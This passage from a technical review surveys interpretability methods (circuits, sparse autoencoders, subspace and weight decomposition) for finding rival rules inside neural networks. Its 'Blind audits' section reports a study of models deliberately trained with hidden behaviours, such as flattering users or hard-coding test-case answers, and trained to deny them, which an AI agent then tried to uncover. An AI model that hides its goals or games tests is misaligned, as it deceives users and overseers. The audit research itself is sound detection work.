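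These totals overstate the number of different computations. For a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and some of the ambiguity comes from where the cut-off for counting a neuron as "on" is set. One neuron is most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1. With a low cut-off it computes NAND, which is on unless both inputs are 1, and with a high cut-off it computes NOR, which is on only if both are 0. The neuron has at least three levels of activity, so a label with only two values loses information.

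Other interpretations differ only in name. A neuron in the next layer can be described as computing "NAND or NOR" or simply NAND. The two descriptions would differ only if NOR were on while NAND was off, which no pair of inputs can produce.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

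Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Spare capacity may therefore partly explain the ambiguity. The task may also contribute, since XOR has only four distinct inputs and a circuit needs to get only four answers right.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers, of three neurons each. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits in pretrained language models are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

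### Stricter tests and simpler explanations

One response is to require more causal evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every state of the network, including the parts the explanation leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where this can help. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does a circuit with only B, or with both.

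Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B, because the two nodes are interchangeable and no neutral preference can favour one. Intervening on the nodes rules out both circuits. If the input is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes.

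The same kind of swap works in the two-rule example. Taking a from a positive training picture and b from a negative one gives a score of 2 − 3 = −1. Rule A alone predicts 2 and rule B alone predicts −3, so neither explains the result. This test doesn't require a picture with conflicting cues, but the analyst does need to know which activations carry a and which carry b. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges a similar difficulty in large networks, where nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways.

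Interventions also stop being good evidence for a decomposition if the analyst may map the network to an algorithm in any way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also obtained perfect scores on interchange interventions with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

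Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this assumption. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such representations in small networks.

Simplicity could also be used to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that it is enough, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for needing one more node. In their experiments, it did not narrow the choice to one explanation. When the analyst is looking for rival rules, preferring the smallest circuit can be counterproductive, because the smallest accurate circuit contains one rule and omits its rival.

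### Is there one true decomposition?

Some researchers question whether uniqueness is the right goal. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation only has to let people predict and control what the network does. Physics has a precedent in Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue against the idea of a "One True Decomposition". Learned dictionaries can divide the same activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single right division, although researchers often treat this variation as a failure to find one. They compare this to biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without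 asking which level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from formal definitions, under which every interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction.

A realist may still hold that the network implements one particular algorithm, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this view also needs evidence that singles that algorithm out. The paper proposes that researchers first state which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. There is then an objective answer to which explanation is best, though several may tie.

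This position seems the most useful for finding rival rules, because the purpose is already clear. An analyst wants to know how many rules the network contains and where they disagree, and may want to remove one. Many levels of description can be legitimate even if some decompositions suit these tasks better than others.

### Which differences matter

The two-rule example shows which disagreements between decompositions are harmful. In each row of the table, the parts add up to a + b on every input, so each row faithfully describes the network's output.

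| Parts | Scores in training (a = 2, b = 3) | Scores in a conflict (a = 2, b = −3) | What the network seems to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 and 3 | 2 and −3 | Two rival rules |
| (2a + b)/3 and (a + 2b)/3 | 2.33 and 2.67 | 0.33 and −1.33 | Two rival rules |
| (a + b)/2 and (a + b)/2 | 2.5 and 2.5 | −0.5 and −0.5 | Two copies of one rule |
| a + b, uncut | 5 | −1 | One rule |
| 4a − 2b and 3b − 3a | 2 and 3 | 14 and −15 | Two fiercely opposed rules |

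The cut by rule and the cut by neuron, in the first two rows, both give two rules that diverge in this conflict, so either is enough for an analyst who only wants a warning. Their results differ when the conflicting texture is faint. With a = 2 and b = −0.5, the original rules still favour different classes, but the two mixtures from the cut by neuron both favour the positive class. The choice of cut also matters to anyone who wants to delete the texture rule, because deleting either mixture leaves part of that rule in the other.

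Cutting the network into equal halves is more harmful, because the halves agree everywhere and the analyst would conclude that the network has a spare copy. In the last row, by contrast, the parts work perfectly in training and disagree wildly in the conflict, but only because each contains large contributions that the other cancels. An analyst who searched for the cut with the most disagreement would therefore infer rules that the network does not have. Forbidding parts that cancel each other would prevent this, but that is a further assumption about what counts as a part.

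Many other ambiguities are harmless here because they do not change how many rules there are or where the rules diverge. Examples are the order and scale of neurons, the choice between "NAND or NOR" and NAND, and the division of one rule into finer steps. It is unclear which kind of ambiguity is more common in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that structurally different circuits were functionally interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not.

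*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well, instead of choosing one arbitrarily. An analyst could then check whether they all agree on the number of rules and on the inputs where the rules diverge. The decompositions in the table do not agree, so an analyst cannot tell that the network contains two rules just by requiring the parts to add up to its output, even on every possible input.

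## Dictionary learning on activations

Dictionary learning chooses among the possible decompositions by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. The usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. But it finds features rather than modules, and sparsity can merge rules that an analyst wants to separate.

### From activations to features

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a single layer. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths,

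f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_enc is a constant offset and σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. A dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 dimensions.

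Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, S weighted by λ, penalises activity in the dictionary. S is often the sum of the feature strengths, with every direction held at length 1 so that the autoencoder cannot reduce the penalty by rescaling. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths on each input. Some versions add a third term to make unused features active again (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

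An autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder has the same two steps and a different target. It reads the input to one of the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each position in a text separately, and learns to predict the block's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λS(f).

Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. Both kinds of transcoder approximate the original computation with new weights, whereas weight decomposition splits the network's existing weights.

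To interpret a feature, people or language models look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common. A feature for stripes is not by itself a texture rule, and the loss does not identify which features would together form a module.

### Why sparsity can merge two rules

Suppose one layer of the two-rule network holds the outputs of the rules as a vector (a, b), which is always (2, 3) on training pictures of the positive class. A dictionary that matches the rules has one direction for a and another for b. It reconstructs the vector using two active features with strengths of 2 and 3, for a penalty of 5λ. A merged dictionary has a single direction along (2, 3) and reconstructs the vector using one feature of strength √13, for a penalty of about 3.61λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the merged dictionary has the lower loss for any positive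 λ. In a TopK autoencoder with k = 1, the dictionary with separate directions cannot reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the merged one can. With k = 2, both can, and they have the same loss.

The analyst would find one feature for the positive class. Deleting it would reduce the score from 5 to 0, which would wrongly suggest that the network contains a single rule. A transcoder could also mislead because its one feature might detect the class from shape alone and still output both contributions, since shape predicts texture on every training picture.

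Leask and colleagues describe a related incentive to merge features in a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features uses two for each object, one for its colour and one for its shape. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per object. Merging takes three more dictionary entries in this example, but it takes fewer entries than separate features when the cues always agree, because only the matching combinations occur.

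### When the cues come apart

In a real classifier, the strength of each cue varies from picture to picture, even within a class. If one picture gives (2.5, 2.5), the merged direction leaves a squared error of 0.48, and adding a second feature lowers the loss if λ is small enough. That feature could lie along the perpendicular direction (3, −2) and record the balance between the two rules instead of restoring them. The table gives the sum of the feature strengths that each dictionary needs and any remaining squared error.

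| Dictionary | Usual picture (2, 3) | Varied picture (2.5, 2.5) | Shape only (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged direction | 3.61 | 3.47, error 0.48 | 1.11, error 2.77 |
| Merged direction and balance | 3.61 | 4.16 | 2.77 |
| One direction per rule | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The dictionary with a balance feature has a lower penalty than the true dictionary on both kinds of training picture, and its features resemble the directions that the Hessian gave when the two contributions varied. The true dictionary has the lower penalty only on the picture without texture, which it can rebuild with one feature. Variation within a class can therefore show that the layer holds more than one quantity, but inputs that contain one cue without the other are much better evidence of what those quantities are.

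Toy experiments in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) fit this account. They used data generated from two features that could fire separately or together. The second feature fired on 20% of inputs that contained the first and on 10% of those that did not. An autoencoder with room for both features learned each one correctly despite the correlation, but one with room for only a single feature mixed the two when the sparsity penalty was weak.

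Earlier layers can also represent rival rules separately, because two pictures of the same class differ in their strokes and surface patterns. A dictionary trained on those layers might contain separate features for corners and stripes, although the analyst would still have to trace which of them influence the answer. Another option is to train the dictionary on broader data than the classifier was trained on.

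Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took the last route with the language model Pythia-70M. They trained a linear classifier on its activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

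The researchers identified 67 autoencoder features that contributed to the answers. They read general text that activated each feature and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, including some that promote words associated with women. Setting those 55 to zero raised the match with profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing 55 neurons instead, even with balanced labels to help choose them, gave a match of only 75.5% with profession.

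The dictionary separated the cues because gender and profession often vary separately in general text. This was an easier case than the one considered here, since the language model already represented both cues before the classifier was trained. The search was also semi-supervised, because the judges knew that profession was the intended rule, although they did not have to name the competing rule in advance.

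Later versions depend more explicitly on knowing the rival in advance. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model, or with a classifier trained on labels for the unwanted signal. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the contributing features faster, but still selects the gender-related ones by hand.

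### Features that split, overlap or vanish

Even with suitable data, a dictionary's features may not be the network's own, so an analyst cannot count the network's rules by counting features. One problem is feature splitting, where a small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one has separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII. Larger dictionaries also combine features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a 49,152-feature dictionary for GPT-2. It accounted for 55% of the variation using about four of its 2,304 components per direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into several components, including ones for scientists, famous people and Germany.

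In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for American cities might not fire on New York because a separate New York feature fires instead. Deleting the general feature to disable a rule about cities would then leave the rule working for New York. Chanin and colleagues report that absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider. Narrower dictionaries are more prone to what they call hedging, where a dictionary with too few features blends correlated ones. On Gemma-2-2B, some hedging remained even with 65,536 features, the widest dictionary they tried.

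The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in initialization. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single feature in the other run. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses features that an analyst would want.

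Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, and more training reduced their share only to about 8%. Autoencoders with a penalty on total strength had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

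The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered information about the plane but learned different directions within it. Similarly, with rival rules, several runs might find the same plane containing a and b but different axes within it.

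Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Each type explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common. Rare features matter here because inputs on which two rules disagree may be rare.

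On real language models, the same researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, against 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained ones. A plausible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Stability is a more demanding test in one respect, because the share of stable features fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic interpretation could still give those features high scores.

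### Clusters of features and contexts

Features that are active on the same inputs can be grouped into larger units. This can bring together features that serve one topic, but it would also put shape and texture features in the same cluster, as grouping neurons by covariance did.

Marks and colleagues clustered contexts instead, using Pythia-70M's activations, its gradients or both, and then traced the features behind the model's predictions in each cluster. The procedure is nearly automatic and produced thousands of circuits. In one cluster, the model predicts the word "to" in two ways. One feature promotes it after words that can take an infinitive, and another responds to the objects of verbs or prepositions. This is a small but real example of finding several mechanisms behind one behaviour without labels, because nobody had to guess the mechanisms in advance. However, the two mechanisms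 may handle different sentences, and the researchers did not look for inputs on which they would lead to different predictions.

### Subspaces that vary separately

Some methods divide the activation space into subspaces instead of finding individual features. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) assumes that features come in groups whose members exclude one another. For instance, the previous word in a text can be "the" or "under", but not both. If each group has its own subspace, the activations in it should lie along a few lines, and each activation should have close neighbours. A subspace that mixes features from different groups contains many more combinations, so its activations are further apart.

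Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the activation space with a matrix R, divides the new coordinates into blocks and looks for the rotation that minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, nearest neighbour of hₙ⁽ˢ⁾),

where N is the number of activations and hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n in block s. During training, the method also estimates the mutual information between blocks, which measures how much one block reveals about another, and merges pairs for which it is high.

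To test the result, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier work had located in GPT-2's circuits, such as the previous token. They changed each piece by copying activations from another input, one subspace at a time. They measured how unevenly the effect was spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 when one subspace has nearly all of it. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering autoencoder features and 0.21 for a random rotation.

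Huang and Hahn ran a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B that is closer to the case of rival rules. The prompts stated a falsehood, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The model could copy the false answer ("Literature") or recall the true one ("Physics"), and it copied about 60% of the time. They then replaced the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model could know nothing, and the model always copied. Replacing the activations in the same subspace with those from a prompt that disrupted only copying did not change how often the model recalled the fact. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected copying.

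Copying and recall give the same answer when a text is accurate and different answers when it is not. They are only partly parallel, because copying requires an earlier mention and recall fails for unfamiliar names, so neither is enough on its own for ordinary text. The researchers found the subspaces without labels but needed specially designed prompts to learn what each did. They caution that nobody knows the detailed circuits in this model.

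In the two-rule example, the method would fail on the training pictures because they give only two distinct vectors, (2, 3) and (−2, −3). Each is repeated many times, so the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero under every rotation. The merging step would then join a and b, because each can be predicted exactly from the other. As with autoencoders, broader data could separate them. The method's resolution is also limited. Blocks in the language-model experiments started at 32 dimensions or more, so a rule with a smaller subspace might share its block with something else.

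### Regions of activation space

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations themselves into groups. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, treats the activation space as a collection of overlapping regions. An activation in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which activations vary around it, and z gives the position along those directions. Training chooses the centres and directions that make the observed activations most probable. The researchers fitted up to 32,000 regions, each with 10 directions, to layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions covered a broad theme such as films, and others covered a single word in different contexts.

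Shafran and colleagues then measured how much of each reconstruction came from parts that judges could interpret, which averaged 96% for the new method and 29% for sparse autoencoders. The gap probably overstates the difference, because the new method has only two parts to judge for each activation and the judging procedures differed. The causal tests are more informative. On a task that requires isolating where Gemma-2-2B represents a place's continent, the new method scored 85.7, compared with 71.7 for sparse autoencoders and 84.2 for a leading supervised method. This test used labels to select the relevant components after unsupervised training.

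The method sorts inputs into regions, but parallel modules act on the same input. In the two-rule example, the training pictures would form one region for each class, and both rules would contribute to each region's centre. If the cues also varied within the class, the directions in Wₖ could span the plane that contains a and b, but any rotation of those directions within the plane would fit the data equally well. The method could still provide a useful warning if the data included a few pictures with conflicting cues. Pictures near (2, −3) might form their own region, and an analyst who looked at them would see that shape and texture disagree.

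### Blind audits

Models with hidden behaviours provide the best test of whether learned features can reveal a rule that nobody suspects. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model without being told its behaviour and submitted ten guesses. It had 16 attempts with each set of tools.

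The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and adding a sparse autoencoder helped little overall. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. That tool used a second language model to write many opening passages, which the model under investigation then continued.

The autoencoder made a clear difference in one case. A model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation went undetected in 15 of 16 ordinary attempts. With the autoencoder, the agent saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

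In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder showed relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not follow them up properly and instead asked general questions about puzzles and code. A third model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examined its internals helped, but having it generate typical user messages exposed the behaviour in most attempts.

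The regulation case shows that learned features can lead an investigator to a behaviour it had no prior reason to suspect, but not that they can reveal a parallel module. The agent identified the model's behaviour and confirmed it by asking questions, but did not identify the mechanism behind it. The behaviours were also easier to find than a rival rule might be, because the training data demonstrated or described each one, and none had to agree with an intended rule on every training example.

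## Decomposing the weights

Dictionary learning describes what a network represents, but a rule is a computation on those representations, which the weights determine. Several methods therefore split the weights into parts and look for the few that matter on each input. The most developed method needs no labels and works on a small language model. Rival rules that agree on all the training data are still a hard case for it, because training may not require both rules and gives little reason to separate them.

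### Why split the weights?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the wider layer in an autoencoder or transcoder can perform computations that the original network could not. The layer may therefore reproduce the right activations through different computations. An analyst who wants to change the network's behaviour also still has to work out which original weights to edit.

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of vectors, like the vectors for rules A and B in the earlier example with mixed neurons. Subtracting one vector leaves a network with the same architecture, which the analyst can run as usual. A vector can span several attention heads or layers, as a rule might. The main assumption is that the network uses only some of these vectors on any one input.

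### The first two versions

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from January 2025, split a network's weights into parts, estimated how much each part contributed to an output, and kept the few with the highest estimates. According to Chrisman and colleagues, the parts were trained so that those few reproduced the network's output, all the parts together added up to the original weights, and each part was simpler than the whole network. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that APD largely recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including two that performed more computations than they had neurons. Getting these results took a lot of tuning, and some parts still combined more than one mechanism. The researchers suspected that keeping only the top few parts was the cause.

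APD also needed a lot of memory, because each part was as large as the whole network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used much smaller parts. They trained a second network to predict which parts each input needed, and tested its predictions by removing the other parts in random amounts. Their method, SPD, was less sensitive to its settings than APD and better at recovering known mechanisms. However, the networks were still toy models, only slightly larger than before.

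Random removal was too weak a test for language models. Even when random removals preserved the output, a chosen set of removals could make the predictions worse than random guesses. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for these harmful removals during training.

### How VPD works

VPD splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents and a remainder:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

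Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, U_c and V_c, whose product U_cV_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activation points along V_c and writes a proportional amount along U_c. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The remainder Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

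A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay fully on. If its importance is 0, turning it down by any amount should leave the output unchanged, however far the other unimportant subcomponents are turned down.

To enforce this, VPD runs the model with each subcomponent multiplied by a mask

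m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. The mask therefore always lies between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3, for example, can run at any strength from 30% to 100%. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the model has to work without it.

VPD chooses r in two ways. The first is random, as in SPD. The second uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r to make the masked model's predictions as different as possible from the original's. VPD measures this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

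Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence under the most harmful masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ over the subcomponents, averaged over positions | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | The same sum, with each gᵖ multiplied by log₂(1 + the subcomponent's total gᵖ in the batch) | 0.0001 |
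| Remainder | The average squared weight in Δ | 10,000,000 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, the importance term is close to a count of the subcomponents each position needs.

The frequency term discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. A training batch has 32,768 positions. Before multiplying by the coefficient, a subcomponent that is important at half of them adds ½ × log₂(16,385), or 7.0. Two subcomponents that are each important at a different quarter of the positions add 6.5 in total, so splitting the jobs lowers the loss.

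Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices has to be a group of subcomponents. A separate clustering step starts with every subcomponent on its own and merges groups to reduce

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + αrᵢ).

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which any member of group i is important, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in the group, and α sets the preference for small groups. Subcomponents that are usually important at the same positions tend to merge. The researchers seldom used this step because most subcomponents were easy to interpret individually. They did not tune α carefully.

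### Why an adversary is needed

A decomposition can reproduce every output of a network without describing how the network works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the example of a lookup table, in which an analyst invents a separate component for each training input, builds it to give the right output on that input, and marks all the others as unimportant for that input. VPD's masks rule this out because they can leave on any combination of the unimportant components, and the invented components would then interfere with each other.

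The same problem affects circuits in a real model. Given "The princess lost", the target model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Switching off everything except six subcomponents raised this to 0.895. Four of the six carried the femaleness of "princess" to the next position, and the other two responded to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely.

The six subcomponents were enough to produce "her", but they left out much of the computation that suppresses other predictions. When an adversary could turn the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was then 0.443.

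### Results on a small language model

Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever meaningfully important, with an average of 205 important at each position.

The original model's loss on held-out text was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent on, 2.84 with random masks, and 3.02 with only the subcomponents whose importance was above 0.5. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so the last result is weaker than it looks.

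The adversary caused much more damage. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. At 40.2, the masked model gives almost no probability to the original's likely next words, although the adversary has changed only the remainder and subcomponents that are supposed to be at least partly unimportant.

The researchers think the decomposition should be more robust, but do not aim for complete robustness. Unused mechanisms may each add a little noise to the output, and this noise normally averages out. An adversary could remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up. To limit this, the evaluation adversary must make the same choices for a whole batch of texts.

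VPD also found mechanisms that span multiple attention heads. One pair of subcomponents made several heads in a layer attend to recent tokens, and ablating one of the pair sharply reduced this attention in all of those heads. Treating each head as a unit would have split this mechanism.

### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four of the model's MLP blocks at once. At the same sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did. But the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output, while VPD was trained to match the model's final predictions.

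VPD lost its lead when the researchers also trained transcoders on the final predictions. The best transcoder raised the loss by 0.18 under the conditions used to train it, compared with 0.32–0.42 for VPD. However, these transcoders did badly when conditions changed. Those trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9–3.5 when their inputs included errors from earlier layers. VPD's increase stayed within 0.32–0.42 in every condition, which suggests that it relied less on compensating for particular errors.

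It also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features the transcoders used grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

VPD was less consistent between random seeds. The closest matches between two runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for U and V taken separately, but only 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Transcoders trained to match each layer's output reached 0.81 on their own vectors. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case runs could disagree without any of them being wrong.

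### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent carries out a particular job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers chose a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its U vector with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples struck a better balance between making the change and preserving other predictions. With only ten examples, fine-tuning was better at preserving the text around emoticons but worse on the dataset as a whole. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few specialised subcomponents.

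### Larger models

The researchers' post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports much weaker results on larger models. In its test, a language model judge had to pick out the one text of five that did not activate a given subcomponent. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For VPD, the judge succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring low importance values did not help much on the larger models.

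Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It learns a dictionary of activation features and gives each feature its own weight component, which is on only when the feature is active. The components must reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, whereas VPD is designed to reproduce the model's final predictions.

The comparison covers one matrix from each model, so it does not show how a full VPD decomposition of a large model would perform. It does suggest that the method needs more than extra computing power. Adding the local target to VPD raised its scores only to 43%, 25% and 24%.

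### Decomposing part of a model

Another way to scale to larger models is to decompose only the mechanisms that matter on chosen inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) does this by training on two streams of text. On the target stream, the adversary can remove the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays in place and holds all the mechanisms that the target text does not use.

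Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the four-layer model, targeting CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made of these subcomponents alone behaved much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried.

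They also studied two common lines of Python code in a 12-layer model, which completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the relevant subcomponents erased either completion with almost no effect on other text. When they swapped the U vectors of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed each line with the other's ending.

This method requires choosing inputs but not guessing the rule that handles them, so it requires less prior knowledge than a labelled probe. To look for rival rules, though, one would naturally choose the training data, where both rules produce the same outputs.

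### Will VPD keep both rules?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not report a test on rival rules, so the calculation here relies only on reasoning from VPD's loss function. It uses the two-rule example, in which rule A adds 2 to the score for the correct class and rule B adds 3.

| Removed | Remaining score | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 3 | 0.03 |
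| Rule B | 2 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0 | 0.65 |

Suppose that each rule is one subcomponent and that its importance is either 0 or 1. Using the published coefficients and batch size, a subcomponent that is always important adds

0.0002 + 0.0001 × log₂(32,769) = 0.0017

to the loss. If the importance network marks A as unimportant, VPD saves this amount but reconstructs the output less accurately. The adversary switches A off completely, for a divergence of 0.028. Random masks leave A partly on, for an average divergence of 0.008. Each has a coefficient of 0.5, so dropping A costs 0.018, about 11 times the saving. VPD should therefore keep both rules in this case.

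Modest changes to the example reverse the result:

| Case | Penalty for keeping A | Cost of dropping A | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.0017 | 0.018 | Keep A |
| Reconstruction terms given a twentieth of their weight | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | Drop A |
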